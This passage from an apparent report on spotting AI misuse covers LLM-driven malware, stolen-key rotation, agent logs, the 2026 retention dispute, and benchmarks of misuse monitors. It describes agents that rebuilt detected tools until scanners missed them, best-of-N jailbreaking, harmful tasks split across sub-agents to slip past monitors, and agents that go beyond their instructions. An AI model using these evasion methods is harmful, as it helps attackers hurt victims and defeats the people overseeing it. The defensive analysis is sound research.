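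The team also searched for prompts inside the files and used a small language model to judge whether each prompt showed malicious intent. This second step can reduce the number of files analysts have to check. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of the 7,000 samples were malicious. An analyst who opened files at random would find about one malicious program in every 350. If the model caught 90 percent of the malicious samples and wrongly flagged one percent of the rest, it would correctly flag 18, miss two, and produce about 70 false flags. Roughly one flag in five would be correct, and a small team could check them all by hand.

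A false alarm also does less harm here than in a police investigation. If an honest developer leaked the key, a thief can still use it, so the provider has reason to cancel it and issue another. The provider can do this without deciding whether anyone meant harm, so a key match can be enough evidence to replace the key even when it is far from enough to accuse anyone.

The most notable discovery was MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely, whichever its operator chooses. It used an OpenAI interface that closed in late 2023, so SentinelOne considers it the earliest known example of malware with a built-in language model, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had deployed it, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for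 authorised security testing. They presented it in September 2025, nearly two years after the interface closed. If someone had used MalTerminal when it was new, the search would have helped investigators but come too late to warn the victims.

### What happens when attackers replace their keys

Closing an attacker's account works for long only if the attacker struggles to get another. According to Google, PROMPTSPY's operators can send new Gemini keys to infected phones without reinstalling the program, so a key that an analyst finds in the original file may be out of date. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTSPY, and its Android security service also blocks known versions of the program.

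Many keys also belong to someone other than the attacker. Google thinks PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys. If so, the account records would lead to another victim rather than to APT28. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an organisation's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, the provider or the rightful owner could notice the pattern of use, perhaps through an unfamiliar bill, but could not tell from it who was responsible.

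The value of closing accounts depends on how quickly the provider acts compared with how quickly the attacker recovers. If d is the average time before closure and s is the time the attacker then needs to find another account, the share of time in which the attacker has access is

d / (d + s)

With the three weeks from Anthropic's case and an invented replacement time of one day, the attacker has access for 21 days out of 22, or about 95 percent of the time. If the provider closes each account within an hour, the share falls to one hour in 25, or 4 percent. But if the attacker already has another working account, the replacement time s is close to zero and access is almost continuous. The provider then has to recognise the malware's requests no matter which account sends them.

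The market for stolen access gives mixed evidence about s. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Higher prices make closed accounts more expensive to replace, and may partly reflect providers' success in closing them. They may also reflect greater demand, and they encourage more theft. CyberInsider describes a credential-collection system whose dashboard could organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including some for AI services. With supplies on that scale, closing one account probably does not delay a well-resourced group for long.

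Google also reports that attackers combine accounts through shared services and automate the registration of new ones. It suggests that providers look for the network infrastructure behind those services, which may remain recognisable when individual accounts change. Prompts may also remain recognisable for longer than keys, because a developer can replace a key without changing the program's requests. All of these signals depend on a provider receiving the requests, so they would not reveal PROMPTLOCK, which ran its model locally.

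### Agents that rebuild detected tools

Static detection can also fail when the malware is an ordinary stored file. In September 2026 Anthropic described GTG-20006, its name for a Russian espionage operation that used Anthropic's Claude model at almost every stage. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian group. The targets included more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

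The group's agents checked whether security products detected its tools, and kept modifying and rebuilding any detected tool until the products no longer detected it. The operators then used the new version against victims. People still chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions, but they no longer had to rebuild the tools themselves.

Unlike HONESTCUE's generated code, these tools remained available for a scanner to examine, but signatures for them no longer stayed useful for long. Suppose defenders need a day to write and distribute a signature. It is useful if the attackers would otherwise use the same tool for another month, but almost useless if agents replace the tool within an hour. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them.

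Anthropic's warning concerns only static detection. A rebuilt tool still has to steal passwords or export mailboxes, and behavioural detection can look for those actions. Signatures also still stop attackers who reuse old tools. But a defender facing a group like GTG-20006 can no longer rely on a clean scan, or expect a published signature to hold the group off for several weeks.

The rebuilding did create a new signal at the AI provider, because Anthropic can recognise when a customer's agents alter a program each time a security product detects it. Anthropic had a much fuller view of the operation than any single victim and eventually disrupted it. By then the group had taken hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority.

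### How far the lesson carries outside computing

A state-backed group used PROMPTSTEAL against real targets, so execution-time acquisition already happens outside the laboratory. The case is a poor guide to how much warning other kinds of misuse would lose, because code can act on a computer as soon as it arrives. Someone who uses an agent to research a physical attack still has to obtain materials. The agent may remove the earlier searches and saved documents, but delivery still takes time, and the chemical seller or DNA supplier may see an order days before any harm.

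But the new signals are probably stronger for malware than for most other misuse. Copies of a program tend to contain the same prompt, so an analyst who finds one copy can search for the rest. By contrast, the man compiling a dossier on Dana types his own request, perhaps only once. SentinelLABS could search a year of files because people had uploaded them to a shared collection, but outside researchers have no comparable collection of private agent runs.

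Malware is also easier to judge. An analyst can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer and watch whether it steals anything. No equivalent test can show whether a request for Dana's address comes from a stalker or from an old friend sending a wedding invitation.

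## What agent logs record, how long they last and who may read them

Private agent runs leave records, usually with the company that runs the agent, the company that serves the model, or both. Those companies decide what to record, how long to keep it and who may read it. The records can give an early warning only if someone may read them before the harm occurs.

### One step of a run, field by field

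The agent searching for Dana opened her running club's results page at minute 12. The example record below, with invented values, shows how a careful agent firm might log that step.

| Field | Sample entry | What an investigator can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Time | May 3, 7:12:08 p.m. | The order of the steps, and how long before the post this one came |
| Run | Run 4471, step 9 | Which other steps belong to the same task |
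| User | Account 208 | Who gave the instruction, if the firm knows its customers |
| Tool | Page reader | Whether the agent was reading, writing, paying or running code |
| Query | Dana's full name and "10K results" | What the agent was looking for |
| Source and version | Club results page, updated April 28 | Where a fact came from, even if the club has since edited the page |
| Result or its hash | The page's text, or a short string computed from it | What the agent read, or whether a surviving copy matches it |
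| Policy decision | Allowed under rule set 12 | Whether a safeguard examined the step, and under which rules |
| Approval | None requested | Whether a person agreed to the step |

The fields are most useful together. The query shows that the agent was looking for one named person, the run number links it to the other queries about her, and the account number links the run to a customer. The policy field shows whether a safeguard examined this step and let it through or never examined it. Engineers need to know which happened so they can decide whether to improve the safeguard or apply it to more steps.

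If the firm keeps only the final answer, an investigator would learn that the harasser found out about Dana's Sunday runs, but not whether he had asked about her weekends or the agent had added them unprompted. Failed steps would also be lost. If the agent had tried to open Dana's private social media account and a check had blocked it, the final answer might not mention the attempt, although it would be better evidence of bad intent than most of the facts in the answer. The log would also contain no signal until the run ends at minute 40.

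Storing every page in full is expensive and creates another copy of Dana's personal details, so the firm might keep a hash of each page instead. If the club's page hasn't changed, the investigator can compute its hash and confirm that the agent read the same text. But if the club has changed even one character and nobody kept the old version, the investigator can learn from the hash only that the page has changed.

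Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the log. One common method is to chain the entries, so that software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone later alters step 9, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash that follows. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the firm has to deposit the latest one now and then with an outsider, such as an auditor. If an entry contains only the hash of a page, the firm can delete the page after a month without breaking the chain. However, no chain can show that the software recorded every step.

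### The 2024 proposal

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early case for such records in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They argued that societies need to know where, why and how people use agents, and who those people are. They assessed three measures. Agent identifiers let a website or other service recognise an agent. Real-time monitoring lets a deployer or tool operator step in while the agent is working. Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs so that investigators can work out afterwards what happened and who was responsible.

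Their proposal therefore relied on logs mainly for examining past runs and on real-time monitoring for early warning. But logs can also give early warning if somebody reads the record of one harmful run in time to anticipate the next.

Chan and colleagues expected deployers to hold the fullest logs. They acknowledged that a deployer might choose not to store inputs to protect users' privacy, but suggested that collecting more data may be justified for high-risk agents. For agents that no deployer runs, they suggested that compute providers, the companies that supply the hardware, could help with oversight.

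They also wanted records to cover harms that emerge slowly. One of their examples is an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates over a long period. The log of one interview might not reveal a bias that is visible across all of the agent's decisions.

The proposal was largely preparation for more capable agents, because agents in 2024 still struggled with some simple tasks. It called for more research into the measures and their side effects, including how such records could concentrate power in a few companies, and did not ask for immediate adoption.

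### A common format with optional contents

Engineers have since built much of what is needed to log agents' activity, though they did so to find out why an agent is slow, expensive or broken. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names and formats for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI cover model requests, agent calls and tool use.

Each operation produces a span, a timed record with its own number and the number of the span that started it. All the spans in one task share a trace number. An analyst can use these numbers to rebuild the task as a tree, with the user's instruction at the root and searches and page visits on the branches. In the sample entry about Dana, a trace number could serve the same purpose as the run field.

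The conventions also have fields for what the agent asked a tool to do and what the tool returned. Because this material is often sensitive, the deployer has to opt in to recording it. A log that follows the conventions can therefore show only that a page reader ran at 7:12 p.m. and took two seconds. An engineer looking for a slow tool needs little more, but someone trying to recognise a stalker would have neither the query nor the page.

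### Where the record breaks up

Even a detailed log covers only what the logging software can observe. An agent may start a sub-agent, another agent that handles part of the task. The agent in the dossier example might ask one sub-agent for Dana's employer, another for her neighbourhood and a third for her weekend habits. If each begins a new run with no reference to the original, the firm's log contains three short, fairly ordinary tasks, and the instruction that explains them is in a fourth record. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had a method for detecting when an agent had created a sub-agent. OpenTelemetry's format has a place to record the link, but the software that starts the sub-agent has to fill it in.

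Attackers already divide work in this way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others. It also kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so a later session's record would not show where they came from.

When an agent uses outside tools, their operators may hold another part of the record. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a reference page for developers, warns that website publishers may keep the addresses an agent requested and details of each request under their own policies. OpenAI gives developers a similar warning about outside tool servers. An AI provider's retention terms therefore do not control how long the running club keeps its server log, whether the provider keeps prompts for 30 days or has signed a zero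 data retention contract.

Retention periods vary widely even for customers of a single provider. Anthropic keeps data for up to 30 days from certain tools that run code on its machines, and it keeps transcripts from the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. When an agent controls a customer's desktop, the screenshots stay on the customer's side. Anthropic keeps transcripts from agents on staff computers for six years by default in its compliance records, which organisations can use to review their staff's activity. A customer with a zero data retention contract can still leave records by using a feature that the contract does not cover, and Anthropic advises such customers not to rely on its software to block these requests.

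An investigator who needs several of these records has to collect them before the first one expires. Suppose the AI provider keeps its records for 30 days, the deployer for a year and the running club for a week. An investigator who starts on day 8 can no longer get the club's record of the visit.

Within that week, the investigator still has to match the agent firm's records to the club's. The firm has a run number, while the club has a time and a data-centre address, so the records share no identifier. Matching by time may be easy for a club page with three visitors an hour, but it is nearly impossible for a search engine that receives thousands of requests a second from the same data centre. An agent identifier attached to each request could link the two sets of records.

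### What a check on one request can miss

Under zero data retention, the AI provider can still check each request while processing it, including the earlier steps that the request contains, so at minute 12 it could read much of what the agent had already found out about Dana. Once the provider discards the request, it can no longer connect this run with the user's other runs, with other accounts, or with sub-agents that received only fragments of the task.

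Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. This might be the full text, a summary or only a count of earlier flags.

Some misuse consists almost entirely of repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Suppose a check stops 99 percent of the variations, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

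1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Over 300 attempts, a check that is right 99 times in 100 still fails to prevent the misuse about 95 percent of the time. If the provider can compare the requests, the repeated attempts stand out long before the 300th, and it can suspend the account without having to identify the request that would have succeeded.

Other series contain no blocked requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that, according to OpenAI, requests that each look like ordinary research can together reveal an attempted cyberattack. Keeping the requests makes it possible to notice such a series, but software still has to interpret it correctly.

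### The retention dispute of 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention contracts, since Anthropic already retained conversations on its consumer plans. It first covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since extended it to their successors.

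By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the content after 30 days unless the automated system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests because it did not want to expose those questions. Anthropic had written in an August report that the rule could hurt its business if rivals did not follow.

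On August 19, OpenAI took the opposite approach, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. Customers can store the content themselves. OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the content encrypted and the customer controls the keys. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were already testing the system.

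Gogia told CBINEWS that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how much original content a provider needs besides its warning signals. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and the customer to hold the case.

On September 1, Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position when its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that keeps the monitored data in cloud storage the customer controls. More than 100 customers had helped develop it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that they included eight members of a financial security group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The public beta followed in November.

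In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For those customers, it suspended the monitoring across requests that it had introduced in June as a safety measure. The concession suggests that large customers objected strongly.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
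|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google when customers use the model through their platforms | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's own cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers may add keys of their own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What the automated system reads | Prompts and outputs from the past 30 days | Prompts and responses across related interactions | A rolling window of prompts and outputs |
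| Who receives a flag | Anthropic | The customer receives the full alert; OpenAI receives its category and severity | The customer |
| Who can open the content | Approved Anthropic reviewers, through a logged process | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |

The table describes OpenAI's system as the company previewed it in August. Both companies' terms have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. It also reserves the right, in its developer documentation, to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers. Under an arrangement it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep and review content that its classifiers flag, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under another arrangement, it keeps encrypted content on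 its own infrastructure but does not allow human review unless the law requires it.

Anthropic's customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so only those who choose all three get the strongest privacy protections. Sources differ on how long customers must keep the data. DeepLearning.AI expected the 30-day minimum to remain, whereas The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies.

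### Who can act on a flag

In Anthropic's newer system, a flag is a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its cloud storage or feed into its existing security software. Pogorelec notes that a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses. The team has to look up the stored conversation to learn what happened, which is practical because the customer holds it.

This arrangement works very well when an access key is stolen. The rightful owner is the victim, can see which of its staff were working at the time and can cancel the key at once. In the earlier case of criminals who used an organisation's key for three weeks, such a flag could have reached the organisation, which was best able to recognise them. An employer is also well placed to deal with an employee who misuses an agent.

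The arrangement is weaker if the customer is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI receives at least the category and severity of an alert and can use them to decide whether to enforce its rules. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going to the customer and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. Anthropic still screens individual requests, but it had described that kind of check as insufficient.

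Separate storage may also make it harder to connect accounts at different organisations. Anthropic argued for retention on the grounds that sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts. Software can compare accounts within one bank's storage, but connecting them with an account at a hospital requires some information to leave both organisations. The announcement does not explain whether this happens. On Amazon's platform and one version of Google's, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, so monitoring is split among more companies.

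Judging how much these differences matter requires measurements. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to one. But neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement gives a measured detection rate or false-alarm rate. Customers can learn from them who holds the data and who receives the flag, but not how often the systems detect misuse that a check on single requests would miss.

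This dispute probably doesn't affect the harasser in the example. The Next Web notes that Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, because zero data retention never applied to them. If he uses a consumer account, he already leaves a record with the provider. The newer systems matter to Dana only if he uses an agent that another business has built under a zero-retention contract. Anthropic's system would then send a flag to the agent's builder, who may know only his email address.

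### Does customer-held storage answer the privacy objection?

A complete log of the search for Dana would contain the dossier. Logs of legitimate work also contain private information, such as a law firm's client secrets or a hospital's diagnoses. Businesses in regulated industries often have strict rules about who may see such material. They told Anthropic that letting another company store their data meant notifying their customers and updating contracts.

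Attackers can also steal stored data, and courts can demand it, as the DeepLearning.AI article points out. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that the suit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never held their data. The strongest practical argument for retaining no data is that the company then has none to hand over.

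Another objection is that the companies have discretion over what they flag. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed the specific criteria its software uses to classify activity as unsafe. Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, so a customer could not predict which of its conversations would be kept beyond the 30 days.

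Customer-held storage addresses much of this. The bank does not need to trust another company's storage, its own trained staff review the flags, and Anthropic's employees cannot read the conversations. It helps less with court orders, because a court could order the customer to produce a record that it might not otherwise have kept. The DeepLearning.AI article notes that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI provider could reach logs on a customer's servers.

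The provider's software still has to read the content, even if employees cannot. Holding the keys does not help a customer who objects to any automated inspection if the software can use those keys. The customer also has to trust that the software looks only for what the provider has described, and that a later update will not change this.

Confidential computing might reduce the trust required. It runs a program in a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. A related technique, remote attestation, produces signed evidence of which program is running, which a customer can check before releasing any data. Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such techniques can provide stronger and more auditable guarantees than a written policy alone. Tetali also acknowledges unresolved problems with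 software updates, appeals and responses to incidents. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that customers still depend on the hardware manufacturer and the abuse-monitoring system. By early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design.

Customer-held storage also does little to protect employees' privacy from their employer, and may reduce it. It gives the company more privacy from its AI provider, but the company may now have a searchable record of employee conversations that would previously have vanished.

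The main drawback for investigators is that evidence becomes harder to collect. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero data retention moves the forensic burden to the customer, and that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record. A police force investigating a group that used accounts at ten companies might have to request logs from all ten, whereas one request to an AI provider might once have been enough.

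### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and help them monitor it once it is in use. The article leaves most of the fields open. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it sets a minimum:

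- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires something different. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. National authorities can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

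Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, even if another company serves the underlying model. A firm that builds a hiring agent on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own brand is the provider of that system, and an employer that uses the agent is the deployer.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moves these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

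The six-month minimum is much longer than the 30 days in the retention dispute, but it applies to different systems. A general research agent is not normally high-risk, so these articles would not require anyone to log the search for Dana. They would cover the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues worried about. If the model behind that agent comes with zero data retention, the employer or the firm that sold the agent will have to keep the log.

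## Recognising misuse from a series of ordinary steps

Even with a complete log and permission to read it in time, somebody or some piece of software still has to judge an unfinished run. By minute 12 of the search for Dana, the agent has opened her employer's staff page and her running club's results. An agent helping a former classmate organise a reunion might have opened the same two pages. Software that reads a run and scores how suspicious it looks is called a monitor, and its task here is to estimate

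P(harm | x₁, x₂, …, xₖ)

which is the probability that the run ends in harm, given the k steps so far. The monitor starts from how common harmful runs are. Each new step then raises or lowers the estimate, depending on how much more often that step occurs in harmful runs than in harmless ones. Plenty of harmless runs include a visit to a page of race results, so the visit barely changes the estimate.

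If the harasser's run and the reunion organiser's run contain the same steps until minute 39, no monitor, however capable, can tell them apart before then from the steps alone. A monitor would need other evidence, such as the wording of the instruction or the history of the account.

### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

Suppose 1 run in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful runs and 1 percent of harmless ones. As with the chemical buyers, about one flag in 1,100 would identify a harmful run. An AI provider that serves ten million runs a day would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

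Monitors can look much more accurate in published tests than they would be in real use, because test sets probably contain far more harm than real traffic does. *StepShield* (2026) tested how well monitors detect rogue runs, in which an agent goes beyond its instructions. The best monitor flagged 95.4 percent of the rogue runs and 5.6 percent of the others. Rogue runs made up 8.1 percent of the test set, so about 60 percent of the monitor's flags were correct. If only 1 run in 100,000 were rogue, about 1 in 5,900 of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

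Combining several signals can help enormously. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the chance that a run is harmful divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the signals = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is a likelihood ratio, how many times more often the signal appears in harmful runs than in harmless ones. For the monitor above, it is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. The odds that a run is harmful start at 1 to 99,999. Three independent signals of this quality multiply those odds by 90 × 90 × 90, or 729,000, raising them to about 7.3 to 1, a probability of about 88 percent.

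The drawback is that only about 73 percent of harmful runs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) will set off all three signals. The table compares the possible rules for ten million runs, of which 100 are harmful.

| Rule for raising a flag | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, used alone | 90 | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Any one of three signals | Nearly 100 | About 297,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
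| At least two of three | 97 | About 3,000 | 1 in 32 |
| All three | 73 | 10 | 88 percent |

The case for the two-out-of-three rule depends on the assumption, used in the table, that the signals are independent. Under that assumption, the rule produces 3,000 flags a day, which a modest team could review.

### Steps in one run share a cause

Signals from the steps of a single run are rarely independent. The steps all follow from one instruction, so a false alarm from one signal usually makes a false alarm from the next more likely. For example, an agent that a company uses to test its own network may look for weak points, check passwords and search for exposed files, all with the owner's permission. A monitor with a signal for each activity could raise three false alarms, all with the same innocent explanation.

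Even modest dependence between the signals makes flags much less reliable. Suppose that after one false alarm, each further signal has a 10 percent chance of also going off, instead of 1 percent. Requiring all three signals then produces about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10, and the share of flags that are right falls from 88 percent to about 7 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, there are about 25,000 false alarms and roughly one flag in 340 is right, which is still better than using one signal alone.

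Evidence from separate sessions may add more than additional text from the same conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of cross-session monitoring, automated analysis that links requests across time, sessions or accounts to find patterns no single request shows. The monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and passes the most suspicious groups to a language model. Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of it. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Additional text within one conversation helped at first, but the benefit levelled off after several thousand words, roughly as one would expect if later steps in a conversation mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

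In tests on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linked monitor caught 65.8 percent of attack campaigns, while a monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The linked monitor also caught them about 30 percent earlier. But Brown and colleagues found that its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The method also needs some record of earlier requests, which a retention contract may prohibit.

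### PreAct-Bench

The most direct test of the inference problem is *PreAct-Bench*, published in June 2026 by researchers at King's College London and elsewhere. It contains 1,000 paired action sequences in five domains: academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Each pair shows the same task carried out once honestly and once with a hidden unethical aim. For example, a member of a university admissions committee publishes criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Any committee might take these steps, but in the unethical version they are preparation for admitting candidates chosen in advance.

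The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write the sequences, each five to ten steps long. They removed phrases that hinted at deception, such as "frame as", and rejected any rewrite that changed more than a quarter of the text. Another model, GPT-4o, rated each step separately. It rated steps from the unethical sequences about as innocent as steps from the honest ones, but found that they served the hidden aim about twice as closely. Monitors saw only the steps before the first openly unethical act.

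The benchmark's score, F1, combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of unethical sequences that the monitor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the sequences are unethical, so a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Any F1 near 0.667 is therefore suspect. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five domains. The table gives averages across domains.

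| Evaluator | All steps before the overt act | First 40 percent of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 0.907 | Not reported |
| GPT-5-mini (wrote the sequences) | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.796 | 0.266 |
| Classifier reading Llama 3.3's internal activity | 0.774 | 0.044 |
| Flagging everything | 0.667 | 0.667 |
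| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a safety classifier | 0.261 | 0.150 |

When shown every step up to the overt act, the better models scored fairly close to people, though the human score is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded volunteers who scored below 0.3. When shown only the first 40 percent of the steps, often just two or three, most models missed nearly all the unethical sequences. GPT-5-mini still scored well, but it may have recognised its own writing. GPT-4o unexpectedly scored higher with fewer steps, but F1 alone can't show whether it recognised more unethical sequences or flagged more sequences of every kind.

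The safety classifiers did worst, probably because their developers had trained them on openly harmful text. Letting a model reason before answering tended to lower its score. Qwen3-30B's score, for example, fell from 0.796 to 0.588. When reasoning models missed a case, they had usually either accepted a procedure because it looked official or assessed each step separately without considering them together.

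GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 percent of the unethical sequences. The test is too small to establish that this solves the base-rate problem. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless sequences could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 1 run in 100,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 430 would be correct at that rate. The sequences are also short, synthetic and in English, whereas a real run may have hundreds of steps.

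### How much of the run a monitor needs

In most other tests, monitors also improve as they see more of a run. *JANUS* (2026) introduced a monitor trained to anticipate risks. When it saw only the first quarter of each run, 28 percent of attacks succeeded on average across three benchmarks, compared with 7.2 percent when it saw the whole run. General-purpose safety classifiers recognise much less at the start. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested them on harmful tasks divided into ordinary-looking steps. None recognised more than 5 percent of tasks from the first step, and the best recognised only 27 percent from all the steps together. One likely reason is that such classifiers typically process each decision independently, as *PASTABench* (2026) points out, so they cannot detect a risk that builds up across steps.

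Partial runs remain hard to judge even when they include a risky action. *HINTBench* (2026), which concerns agents that go wrong without an attacker, cut its unsafe runs just after the first risky action. The best model scored 64 out of 100 on these, compared with 80 on complete runs.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found the opposite. Nearly all of its models got worse as they saw more of the first five steps. The opening action often revealed the aim, such as a search in a restricted category, and the harmless set-up steps that followed made the evidence less clear. The two results are compatible because the value of an early step depends on whether it reveals the aim. The harasser names Dana in the instruction, so minute 0 may give a monitor more evidence than the next ten page visits.

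A monitor can recognise a harmful run but flag it at the wrong moment. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) used about 6,200 synthetic transcripts and marked a window in each harmful one, from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the overall goal. Where users had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at ranking harmful transcripts above harmless ones, but placed their first flag inside the window in only 33 to 50 percent of harmful cases. Most misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps.

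Whether a flag comes "too early" depends on what it is for. Automatically halting work at a preparatory step would interrupt many people doing ordinary work, but a flag that only prompts someone to look is more valuable when it comes early, provided there are few enough flags to review. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, which would be far too many to review at a large provider.

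*DreamGuard* (2026) reports much better timing. Its monitor keeps a running estimate of risk, so weak signs from earlier steps still count. On one benchmark, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of cases. This suggests that training for the task can make a large difference, though one benchmark does not show how a monitor will perform on the mixed traffic of a general research agent.

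Monitors can also flag transcripts in which the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful, and most monitors still flagged 28 to 48 percent of them. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, includes a case in which the score crossed the alarm threshold when the user made the request, before the agent had done anything. The difficulty there was to avoid stopping an agent that was about to do the right thing. For early warning, however, a refused request is still evidence about the user, who may ask again elsewhere, and a system that treats every such flag as a false alarm would discard that evidence.

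A more ambitious approach is to forecast the consequences of each action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this on office-style digital tasks and simulated household chores. Forecasts became less reliable further ahead, but overall accuracy hid this, because if 5 steps in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is still right 95 percent of the time.

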